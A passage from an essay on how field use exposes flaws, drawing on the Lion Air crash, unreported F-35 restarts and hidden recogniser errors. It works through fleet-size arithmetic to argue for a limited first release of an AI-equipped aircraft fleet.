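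Field use yields safety data only if somebody collects it, which is easy to take for granted. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out the shaking control column and the repeated nose-down movements. The mechanics did not find the fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart their mission systems in flight, and DOT&E reports that they have often failed to mention it afterwards, while the maintenance system cannot record the restarts automatically. Collecting data on a trained recogniser's errors is harder still, because an operator who believes a wrong answer does not know there is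 an error to report.

The size of the fleet matters too, since every aircraft with the same network has the same flaw. Suppose a flaw causes a crash once in 1,000 flight hours, and each aircraft flies ten hours a week. Four test aircraft would take 25 weeks on average to reveal it. A fleet of 500 would reveal it in less than two days, but would lose five aircraft a week until someone grounded the fleet. Twenty aircraft would take about five weeks and would probably lose one. The Air Force could limit its first release to twenty aircraft, flown over unpopulated land without live weapons. This would give it most of the speed that Helfrich and Alexander want at a much lower risk, provided it waited for the results before ordering the other 480.
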